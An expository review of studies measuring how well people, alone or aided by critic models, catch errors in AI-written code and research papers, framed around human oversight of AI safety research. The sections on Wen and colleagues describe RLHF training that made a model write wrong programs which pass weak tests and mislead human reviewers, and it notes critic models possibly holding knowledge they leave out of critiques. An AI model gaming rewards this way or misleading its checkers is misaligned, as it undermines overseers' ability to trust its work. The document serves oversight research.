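# Empirical studies of humans judging AI-generated code, papers and research ideas

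## What checking research requires, and how well human reviewers did before AI

Studies of how humans judge AI-generated research measure how well people can tell good work from bad. The work may be code, a research proposal or a complete scientific paper. The AI systems are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text that can write prose and code. Researchers have run such studies since 2022, at first on code with known bugs and later on whole papers. AI systems can now produce papers from start to finish. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called The AI Scientist that proposes an idea, writes and runs the code, and drafts the manuscript.

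Part of the interest in these studies comes from AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from causing harm. Under some plans in that field, AI systems would do much of the safety research and people would check the results. Each round of work would build on what people accepted in the round before. If they accepted a faulty method for detecting deception in a model, for instance, later projects would use it and inherit the fault. Progress would therefore depend on people accepting sound results and rejecting unsound ones. Experiments can measure how reliably they do this.

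### Whether checking is easier than producing

The usual reason for confidence in human supervision is that checking work is easier than producing it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some trial and error, while confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes a few seconds. A mathematician can follow a proof she could never have found, and a programmer can run tests on code that would have taken him a week to write. If research in general works this way, people can supervise systems more capable than they are by checking work they could not have produced themselves.

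This holds only where a flaw is visible to someone who looks for it. Anyone can detect a wrong factorisation by multiplying the factors. But when a medical paper reports a relative risk of 1.70 where the authors' own analysis gave 1.07, nothing on the page reveals the error. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on errors in published statistics, uses this example and explains that peer review is unlikely to catch it because reviewers seldom have the data or the analysis code, and would not realistically have time to go through them. Reviewers face the same problem with an experiment that the authors ran five times and reported once, or a program that does something other than what the methods section describes. A reviewer has to redo part of the work to check such a claim, which brings the effort of checking closer to the effort of producing.

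### How errors add up

Reviewers who judge papers better than chance can still accept as many unsound papers as sound ones if most of the papers they review are unsound. Suppose AI systems write 100 papers, of which 30 are sound, and reviewers accept 70% of the sound papers and 30% of the unsound ones. They accept 21 sound papers and 21 unsound ones, so only half of the accepted papers are sound. In general, if *s* is the share of papers that are sound, and reviewers accept a fraction *a* of the sound papers and *b* of the unsound ones, the sound share of the accepted papers is *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

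If stricter reviewers accept only 10% of the unsound papers, 7 get through, and 21 of the 28 accepted papers are sound, or 75%. That may be tolerable for one paper read alone. But if five accepted results depend on one another, the chance that all five are sound is 0.75 to the fifth power, or about 24%, assuming that the errors are independent. To raise that chance to 90%, reviewers would have to accept fewer than one in 150 unsound papers while still accepting 70% of the sound ones. Accepting more sound papers helps much less than rejecting more unsound ones. Reviewers who accepted every sound paper, but still accepted 30% of the unsound ones, would raise the sound share only from 50% to 59%.

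Independence is a strong assumption and probably false. When one AI system writes all the papers and the same people check them, the same blind spot can let the same kind of mistake through repeatedly. Failures then cluster, so more than 24% of the chains are wholly sound, and the broken chains tend to be broken in several places. The calculation also leaves out later correction. People often discover that a result is false when they try to build on it, although that takes time and does not always happen.

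### Flaws, scores and answer keys

To estimate a quantity like *b*, researchers need an independent standard to score reviewers against, called the ground truth. It can be a known bug, a test that the code has to pass, a project that someone has carried out, or a log of what happened. Researchers can then compute a reviewer's hit rate, which is the share of the real flaws that the reviewer finds. They can also count false alarms, which are reported flaws that are not flaws. When a language model raises a false alarm, papers often call it a hallucinated bug. A hit rate means little without the number of false alarms, because a reviewer could get a perfect hit rate by objecting to every line.

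One way to get a ground truth is to use planted flaws, which are errors that experimenters deliberately put into a piece of work. Because the experimenters know where the errors are, they can score a reviewer exactly, for example as having found three out of nine. But experimenters plant mistakes that they can think of and describe in a sentence, and often plant many more than an ordinary paper contains. The text around a planted error may also no longer fit it, whereas an author who makes a mistake in good faith writes the rest of the paper to agree with it, which may make the mistake harder to see.

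Natural flaws, the errors that a human or AI author made unintentionally, do not have this problem, but nobody has a complete list of them. A hit rate therefore covers only the known flaws, and a complaint that matches none of them could be a false alarm or a real flaw that nobody had noticed.

When there is no ground truth, researchers can still measure reviewer agreement, which is how often or how closely separate reviewers' verdicts on the same work match. Agreement is easier to measure than accuracy, but it is also easier to read too much into. A disagreement about whether a proof is valid shows that one reviewer is wrong, but reviewers who agree may both be wrong.

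### Planted errors in medical papers

The best-known measurements of human reviewers come from the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the journal had accepted, added eight errors and sent it to 420 reviewers. Of these, 221 (53%) sent back a report. On average, they commented on two of the eight errors (about 25%). According to *The Peer Review Process*, a later survey of peer review, no reviewer found more than five.

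In this trial, Godlee and her colleagues counted the errors reviewers found to test whether they do better under blind review, in which the reviewer is not told who produced the work, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a difference to the number of errors found, with group averages ranging from 1.7 to 2.1. Blinding may have affected reviewers' recommendations. The odds that a blinded reviewer recommended rejection were about half those of a reviewer who knew the authors' names, although the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.3 to 1.0) reaches 1.0, which would mean no effect. If the difference is real, knowing the authors' names made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection, even though they found about the same number of errors.

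*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports on a later, larger trial at the same journal, in which 607 *BMJ* reviewers were asked to review the same three papers. The researchers had planted nine major and five minor methodological errors in each paper. (In 2026 researchers gave this test to language models.) On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). The slight rise may not be due to practice, because two thirds of the reviewers received some training after the first paper, and those who dropped out at that point had found fewer errors than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67).

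*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier article on the same trial, describes the design. The test papers were altered versions of published randomised trials about the organisation of clinical work. The team chose this topic because it applies to all areas of health care. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study. Two researchers separately counted the errors each reviewer reported, without knowing the reviewer's group, and their counts matched closely.

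Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors, but only briefly. On the second paper, reviewers who had worked through a self-taught package found 3.14 major errors on average and those who had attended a one-day workshop found 2.96, compared with 2.13 for reviewers with no training. Six months after the training, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Cochrane, which compiles reviews of medical research, later examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve the detection of errors.

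Although reviewers found only 30% of the errors, most correctly recommended rejection, which the number of errors warranted for all three papers. On the second paper, 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejection, although they had found barely two of the nine major errors. One serious error is enough to justify rejection, so a paper with nine gives reviewers many chances to reach the right verdict. If a reviewer caught each error with a probability of 0.3, independently of the others, the chance of missing all nine would be about 4%. With a single error in the paper, the chance of missing it would be 70%, and three such reviewers working separately would all miss it about a third of the time. Real detection is not independent, because some errors are much easier to see than others, but AI-written work with one decisive error is still a harder case than anything the *BMJ* reviewers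 faced.

### Stopping at the first fatal flaw

Low detection rates may also understate how many errors reviewers can find. A reviewer who has found grounds to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking, because the verdict will not change and the review is usually unpaid. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, received the *BMJ*'s paper with eight planted errors without knowing that it was part of an experiment. She recalled in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had listed three fatal flaws and told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable. She offered to take a closer look if they wanted more, but they did not ask. In a count of errors, she would have missed the other five, and she was sure that many other reviewers had done the same.

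Richard Smith, the journal's former editor, replied that as far as he could remember she was wrong about the others, and that the journal had run similar studies more than once. He also rejected her complaint that the tests treated reviewing as a search for technical errors, since some of the planted errors concerned interpretation. Neither offered data on how many reviewers had stopped early. Schroter and colleagues (2004) name stopping early as a possible weakness of their own trial, and King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, mention journal reviewers who look for a fatal flaw on page 3 so that they can stop reading.

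In the 2008 results from Schroter and colleagues, reviewers who rejected the papers found more errors than those who did not. This is some evidence against early stopping as the main reason for the low counts, because reviewers who stopped once they had grounds to reject should have listed fewer errors than the rest. Biased randomisation, a faulty procedure for assigning patients to treatments, was the error that reviewers caught most often in all three papers. Over 60% of the rejecting reviewers named it, against fewer than 40% of the others. Early stopping probably lowers the measured hit rate among reviewers who reject, though nobody has established by how much, but it cannot explain why the others missed so many errors.

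A reviewer can stop at the first fatal flaw if a journal editor only has to accept or reject the paper, but a team that plans to fix the work and build on it needs to know about the other flaws too.

### Natural errors in a published trial

Tests with natural flaws have produced no better results. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 readers to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of a published study of stem cell treatment for heart failure. The study contained dozens of discrepancies, defined as pairs of statements that cannot both be true. The readers found 4.7% of them, and 62% of the readers found none. Half of the readers were medical students and the median reading time was 20 minutes, so this was not a panel of expert referees. But participants who had published research and spent at least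 the median time still found only 11.5%.

These flaws were unusually visible. One table reported 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient counts for half a percent. Another showed a measurement going from 1,546 to 1,539 and listed the change as −29.3 instead of −7. Anyone can confirm either mistake in seconds once someone has pointed to it. But a reviewer first has to find it among hundreds of correct numbers, which counts against the simplest form of the argument that checking is easier than producing. When Cole and his colleagues asked the readers afterwards what they had been doing, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the first two tables. Many had been reading for the conclusions, as people normally do.

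The answer key was imperfect in this study too. The team knew of 37 discrepancies before the study began, and the readers found two more. During peer review of their article, the team also agreed to stop counting most of the statistically significant differences that the trial report had failed to mark as significant, because these did not meet the strict definition and the readers could reasonably have passed over them. Peer reviewers have done somewhat better with natural flaws, though not well. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

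### Two committees for the same paper

In machine learning, the field in which most AI-written papers now appear, the baseline for human reviewers measures how often they agree rather than how many errors they find. In 2014, the programme chairs of NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, neither of which saw the other's reviews. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the results. The committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9% (the paper prints 25.0%). One committee accepted 44 papers, and the other accepted 22 of those.

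Cortes and Lawrence trace the inconsistency to the scores. They model reviewer *j*'s score for paper *i* as the sum of three parts, *y*<sub>ij</sub> = *f*<sub>i</sub> + *b*<sub>j</sub> + *ε*<sub>ij</sub>. Here *f*<sub>i</sub> is the quality on which all reviewers agree, *b*<sub>j</sub> is how generous the reviewer generally is (unrelated to the acceptance rate *b* above), and *ε*<sub>ij</sub> is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. Fitting the model to about 6,000 scores gives these parts variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. Apart from differences in generosity, half of the variation in scores is opinion that other reviewers do not share. The model therefore predicts a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50, between the two committees. The measured correlation was 0.55.

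The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with more papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same average rate, 22.7%, would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. The other committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers (50.6%). The 23.0% somewhat understates disagreement, because 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews count as agreements. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 26.6%. Yamada and colleagues restate the result as a balanced accuracy of 0.66, where guessing would score 0.5. They treat one committee's decisions as the right answers for the other, so the figure still measures agreement.

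Only some of these splits arose because one committee caught an error that the other missed. The chairs surveyed the people who had overseen the reviews of the 203 disputed papers and got answers about 99 of them. In 48% of the answers, the respondent called the paper a borderline case that could have gone either way. Other disputes were about how much a contribution was worth. In others, one committee had found a significant problem, such as an incorrect proof or a methodological flaw, and the other had not. The conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. Under this exception, the chairs rejected four papers that one committee had wanted to accept. In two further cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Four is a lower bound on the serious errors that a committee passed, because this design cannot detect an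 error that both committees overlooked.

On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. If every paper had one correct verdict, a disagreement rate of 23% would mean that the committees were wrong at least 11.5% of the time on average, because one committee must be wrong whenever the two disagree. The true error rate could be much higher, but it can't be determined from agreement data. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references, which would agree perfectly but make the same mistakes.

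Cortes and Lawrence had no ground truth for paper quality, so they used citations as a rough measure of which papers turned out to matter. Among the papers accepted in 2014, review scores had no significant correlation with later citations (0.05, with a standard error of about the same size). Among the rejected papers that they could trace to publication elsewhere, those with lower scores tended to have fewer citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Identifying poor papers is the more useful skill for people who have to filter AI output, though a correct paper can get few citations and a wrong one can get many.

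## Finding inserted bugs with the help of a critic model, 2022–2024

Some of the discrepancies in the stem cell trial report were easy to confirm once someone had pointed them out. From 2022, researchers at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, tested whether a language model could point out faults for people to confirm. They built critic models, which are trained or prompted to criticise another model's output. A person reads the criticisms alongside the work, throws out the wrong ones and keeps the rest. If this works, people only have to confirm faults instead of searching for them.

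### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. The models learned from examples written by paid labelers. In one example, a text about a quiet king who does everything himself ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve". A summary of the setting placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

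In the main experiment, labelers had to write as many critiques of a summary as they could. Half worked alone, and the other half saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a labeler wrote the other two, one in good faith and one deliberately misleading, with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. Six labelers who had not seen the text before each critiqued one summary, with or without the model's help.

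Labelers with help found about 50% more critiques than those working alone. They found something to criticise in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6. Most of the extra critiques concerned minor faults, but the number of major and critical ones also rose.

The misleading summaries provide a check on whether labelers simply accepted whatever the model suggested, because their writers had recorded the flaws they planted. Labelers found 27% of these flaws working alone and 45% with the model's help, with a standard error of 5 points on each figure. The writers also judged whether the labelers' critiques were valid, and accepted 73% of those written without help and 71% of those written with it. Labelers averaged 0.62 valid critiques per summary without help and 0.96 with it, which implies about 0.23 and 0.39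 invalid ones. The critic therefore increased invalid critiques by at least as large a proportion as valid ones.

Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws. The task took people up to about ten minutes, and Saunders and colleagues did not consider it hard. They warned that the benefit might not carry over to harder tasks.

They also examined whether a model's critiques reveal every flaw it can detect, since a model can estimate the probability that a summary is flawed without naming any flaw. The researchers used two methods to choose between two summaries that answered the same question. The first method kept the summary that the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, people judged whether each critique was valid and how severe the fault was, and the summary with the milder fault was kept. If the model's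 ratings select better summaries than its critiques do, the model is detecting flaws that its critiques don't describe.

For summaries, the ratings did select better answers, and the gap was about the same size for small and large models. The gap was in the same direction for logic puzzles but in the opposite direction for addition problems and reading comprehension questions. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not express as critiques. They also mention a less worrying explanation for the summaries, that a model might recognise the style of a labeler whose answers are often faulty and mark an answer down without detecting any particular fault. Either way, the supervisor has a problem, because a person can check a written critique against the text but can't do much with a bare probability.

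### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code, where it is somewhat easier to tell whether a reported fault is real. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare ChatGPT's answers, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes ChatGPT towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people overlook a bug, this training can reward ChatGPT for writing it. The team therefore trained a critic called CriticGPT, based on GPT-4, to help the contractors who rate the answers.

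The data came from ChatGPT's training pipeline. The researchers selected answers that were at least half Python code and asked contractors to insert a subtle bug into each. In the paper's example, a user requests a function that makes a list of *n* lists. The original answer, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, creates *n* separate empty lists. The contractor changes it to `[[]] * n`. With *n* = 3, both versions print three empty lists, but the second contains the same list three times, so if a user adds 5 to the first list, it appears in all three. A test that checked only the function's return value would pass the faulty version.

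After inserting a bug, the contractor described it as if she had caught it in a code review. She also had to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. If the model caught it every time, she had to make the bug trickier. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from her own description of the bug. She rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it missed any severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick (a trivial complaint) or a problem that did not exist. She also rated its overall quality. For the list function, a critique might explain that all the lists are the same list, or complain that the function's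 name is not descriptive enough. A contractor who had not known about the bug might have preferred the second critique if it was better written.

The researchers trained a reward model to predict these overall ratings, then used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Most of the training data contained inserted bugs. Critics trained only on comparisons of unmodified code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs in automated tests. The researchers suspect that, without a known bug to refer to, contractors agreed too little for the reward model to learn from their ratings.

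### Longer critiques and false alarms

A critic that makes more complaints is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to raise false alarms. Reinforcement learning alone made CriticGPT cautious. On natural bugs, its critiques could be less complete than those of ordinary ChatGPT, although more of its complaints were correct. The researchers therefore added a search step called Force Sampling Beam Search. A critique consists of quoted passages of code with a comment on each, and the search forces the model to quote passages that it might otherwise have left alone. It samples 28 times for each answer and selects the critique with the highest value of

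*reward model score* + *length modifier* × *number of quoted passages*.

Suppose one critique quotes two passages and has a reward model score of 1.0, while another quotes five and has a score of 0.6. With a length modifier of 0.1 per quoted passage, the totals are 1.2 and 1.1, so the short critique wins. With a modifier of 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.6, so the long one wins. Raising the modifier makes the critic more thorough without retraining the model, but it also produces more false alarms. In its standard setting, CriticGPT quoted four passages on average.

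McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT. To find out, they would have had to collect data and train a model separately for each setting, which was too expensive.

### What the contractors and the critics found

To compare CriticGPT with people, the researchers had contractors review code and write critiques without help. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. CriticGPT and ChatGPT, which was given only a prompt, both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and CriticGPT caught the most. The paper charts these rates but doesn't give the percentages. In direct comparisons, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time.

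The choice of bugs probably did not favour the models, since contractors were supposed to insert bugs that a critic had missed at least once. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' low hit rate mainly to short reviews, then to unfamiliar Python libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. They write that some people could surely outperform the models. The contractors were a representative sample of those who rate ChatGPT's code, so the comparison applies to the people OpenAI relied on, not to the best available programmers.

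The models' advantage was smaller on natural flaws, which were errors that ChatGPT had made and an earlier contractor had pointed out. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a contractor's in 62.8% of comparisons. The reported range of 60.5% to 65.1% is a 69% confidence interval, and the usual 95% interval would be about twice as wide. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the work, also reports a 63% preference for CriticGPT on natural bugs, but compares its critiques with ChatGPT's rather than a contractor's.

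The paper also expresses preferences on the Elo scale, where a lead of *D* points corresponds to a preference rate of 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>). CriticGPT's lead over the contractors was more than 240 points on inserted bugs and about 90 on natural ones. Part of the drop came from using only natural bugs that a person had already caught, which were easier for people than ChatGPT's errors in general. Training also contributed, because the version of CriticGPT without the search step learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A critic's hit rate on inserted errors is therefore an unreliable guide to how well it finds the errors that models make by themselves, especially if it was trained on the same sort of inserted errors.

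Contractors also worked with CriticGPT, starting from its critique and deleting, editing or adding comments as they chose. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. On natural bugs, raters preferred the resulting critiques to those of unaided contractors in 60.4% of comparisons, about as often as they preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to those of unaided contractors. The teams' critiques were much more complete than those of unaided contractors, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. The contractors helped by removing false alarms, so the teams reported fewer hallucinated bugs than either model, though still more than unaided contractors.

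In another test, again without the search step, CriticGPT reviewed a large amount of ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

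This result suggests that ordinary quality control had missed many errors, but the two percentages are not directly comparable. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and the contractors who reviewed those answers could see its argument. Some of them may have accepted a false complaint, and no independent standard was available to check for this. In the other 76% of cases, the contractors did not confirm a problem of that severity.

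### From better critiques to reliable oversight

The people who rated the critiques already knew what the inserted bug was. During training, the contractor who had inserted a bug also judged whether a critique caught it, and in the final tests the raters saw a description of the bug. OpenAI explains that this made it easy to tell when a critique had caught the bug. McAleese and colleagues add that contractors may otherwise struggle to verify obscure claims or to notice what a critique has missed. These are good reasons for the design, but a real supervisor, who has no description of the bug, may face the same difficulties.

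The paper's samples show how hard it can be to judge a critique. In one, ChatGPT had written a function that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checks whether the file's path begins with those characters, so it would also accept a file in "/safedir_private". CriticGPT correctly reported this but overstated the severity of other issues in the same code. In another sample, CriticGPT criticised an encryption program for the name it gives an imported library and for discarding a tag that protects messages against tampering. The caption says that at least one of CriticGPT's comments is a hallucinated bug, but doesn't identify which. A reader who does not know the library would have trouble working that out.

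Contractors agreed with each other most on whether a critique mentioned the known bug. They often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary low-rated code was better overall, but agreement improved significantly when the code contained an inserted bug with a description.

The study's most direct measurement of human accuracy was an experiment, reported in an appendix, that tested whether critiques help people identify correct code. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help significantly. The researchers suspect this was because they used more computation on the solutions than on the critiques, since they sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but gave the critic only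 one attempt at each. A stronger critic might do better.

Both of the main test sets also consisted of code with known bugs. They show how often critics report nonexistent problems in faulty code, but not how often a contractor with a critic would reject correct code. Without that rate, nobody can calculate what share of the accepted code would be correct.

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The answers were short, averaging between 300 and 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and none involved several files. The study did not cover bugs spread over many lines. The rate of hallucinated bugs was still quite high, and OpenAI reports that contractors sometimes made mistakes after reading about them. The researchers assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better ChatGPT, but did not train one to test this. They note that the assumption could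 fail if critics introduce consistent biases into the ratings.

### Critic models on code in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has since begun using a model to review every change its developers propose to the company's code, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), a talk by one of the researchers behind CriticGPT. Over 80% of the developers' reactions were positive. The reviewer did significantly better when it could consult the whole codebase than when it saw only the changed lines, which addresses one limit of the 2024 study.

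ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a software vendor's summary of OpenAI's account, reports that developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. OpenAI had tuned the reviewer to avoid false alarms, even if it missed more bugs, to keep developers' trust. These figures show that developers find the comments useful, but they don't measure the share of bugs the reviewer catches, because they leave out bugs that both the model and the developer overlook. Trębacz also named a new risk, that developers come to rely on the reviewer too much.

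Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, measured how accurately AI models review patches, which are proposed changes to existing code. AI systems had written the patches to fix reported problems in Django, a framework for building websites. All passed a standard benchmark's tests, but some failed a stricter set. After the researchers corrected some labels, 55 patches counted as wrong and 35 as correct. Three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The reviewers could run code and write their own tests. Unlike CriticGPT, they gave a verdict with no person involved.

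| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 (low / medium / high effort) | Correct patches rejected, of 35 (low / medium / high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 / 26 / 25 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 / 33 / 27 | 2 / 3 / 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 / 35 / 28 | 2 / 7 / 4 |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. The researchers estimate that about one in six patches that pass the ordinary Django tests is wrong, so 83.3% would be correct without any review. Of the patches that Opus accepts at high effort, 91.2% would be correct. If half of the incoming patches were wrong, only 67.5% of the accepted ones would be correct. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, a company whose software uses this kind of AI review, but they conclude that no setting is a strong safeguard.

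Many reviewers described the defect but accepted the patch anyway. The nine combinations of model and effort produced 495 reviews of wrong patches, and 290 of these reviews accepted the patch. Of those 290, 111 named the defect that made the patch wrong, and another 64 named part of it. The measure used for CriticGPT, which is whether a critique mentions the known bug, would count the 111 reviews as hits, along with the 146 rejections that named the defect. That gives a hit rate of 52%, but only 29% of the reviews both named the defect and rejected the patch.

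Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable, because the stricter tests derive from the official fix for each problem and can require behaviour that the original report never asked for. A language model that classified the 55 wrong patches judged that the tests did this for 32 of them, which accounted for 188 of the 290 acceptances. It found only six patches where the report clearly required the tested behaviour, and Opus accepted one of the six at medium and at high effort. Language models also classified which reviews had named the defect, and no person validated either classification.

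False alarms had a similar cause. In 18 of the 27 rejections of correct patches, the reviewer cited a real defect that the official fix shares, and in only one did the reviewer cite a defect that did not occur. Hallucinated bugs were therefore a minor problem among the complaints that led these reviewers to reject a patch. Most of their disputed verdicts depended on whether a real defect mattered for the task. Some reviewers described a defect but accepted the patch, and Shen and colleagues did not determine how often these reviewers had judged the defect to be outside the task.

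## Reviewing AI-written code without knowing where the faults are, 2024–2026

The people who rated CriticGPT's critiques had a description of the bug, which a supervisor who has to accept or reject a new program lacks. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) put people in the supervisor's position to find out whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT, makes programs harder to judge by rewarding wrong ones that look right.

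### Training a model to win approval

The researchers trained a small open code model to imitate correct solutions to difficult programming problems. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning and compared the programs it wrote before and after this second stage. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded the model whenever its program passed the problem's two simplest tests, defined as those the earlier model's programs passed most often. They chose this substitute because people in a pilot study had judged programs largely by running a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average.

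Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged programs from both versions of the model on 250 problems. They had ten minutes per program and could run it and write their own tests. They did not know which version had written it, and no student saw the same problem twice. They were paid more for correct verdicts. A program counted as correct only if it passed the problem's full set of tests, 34 on average.

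After the second stage of training, the share of programs the students accepted rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the share of correct programs barely rose. Their verdicts were wrong 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3%. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the students accepted 29.6% of the earlier model's programs and 47.9% of the later model's. At those rates, if half of each model's programs were correct and the students accepted 70% of the correct ones, the share of accepted programs that were correct would fall from 70% for the earlier model to 59% for the later one.

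Nine of the ten people made more errors on the later model's programs, but the sample was small and the increase in the error rate was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

The later model's wrong programs passed the students' checks. They could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one example, the later model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, yet the students' tests found faults only in the earlier model's program. The later programs were also harder to read, with more tangled loops and conditions and fewer helper functions (small named parts that a reader can check separately). Students who could not follow the logic had to depend on their tests. The later model also made fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first, such as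 reading past the end of a list.

### The time limit and the reward

The students had ten minutes to judge each program, whichever version of the model wrote it, and they did not work less hard on the later version's programs. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 for the earlier version's, and wrote slightly more tests. But both averages are close to the 600-second limit, so many students probably ran out of time. With an hour per program, they might have caught more of the errors in the convoluted code, and the gap might have narrowed, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit. More time would not necessarily have solved the problem, since OpenAI's contractors took far longer and still missed many of the inserted bugs.

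The reward matters more. Two simple tests measure correctness poorly, and a developer with a full set of tests would have no reason to use only two. When the researchers rewarded the model for passing all the tests, its programs became more correct, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. Reinforcement learning made wrong code more convincing here because wrong code could earn the reward, and it therefore does not have this effect in general.

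The researchers chose the weak reward to imitate human judgment, and it did so fairly well. It correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one student's verdicts and another's. Actual correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49. In a second experiment, on questions about long passages, the team used reward models trained on real human judgments. People had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right after reading the model's argument for it. They accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the model was trained and 65.1% afterwards, even though the reward model was based on judgments made without a time limit. With a reward model based on votes from a public website where users compare chatbots, the rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The effect therefore does not depend on the two-test reward, but it may not be as large for today's much bigger models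 or for professional programmers.

### Patches that pass the tests

Rewarding a model for passing a full set of tests avoids relying on weak human approval, but tests also miss problems. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has examined how many problems reviewers find in code that passes tests. For its *Research Update* (2025), an AI system based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. On average, 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points) passed the tests written by the person who made the original change. METR staff reviewed 15 attempts and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's code.

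Only four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests, and one of the four still got the core function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other quality problems. The staff estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, compared with the average of 1.3 hours people had taken to do the original tasks. Four patches are too few to give a reliable rate, and the reviewers were not the people who normally decide what these projects accept.

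Those people are called maintainers, and in a larger study METR (2026) recruited four of them from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 real problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores patches by running tests. Five models had written the patches, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet (2025). In the main analysis, METR used the maintainers' decisions only for patches that had passed the tests and counted the rest as rejected.

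As a control for their own inconsistency, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged before the study. They said they would merge only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every score by 0.68, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers said they would merge 34% of its patches.

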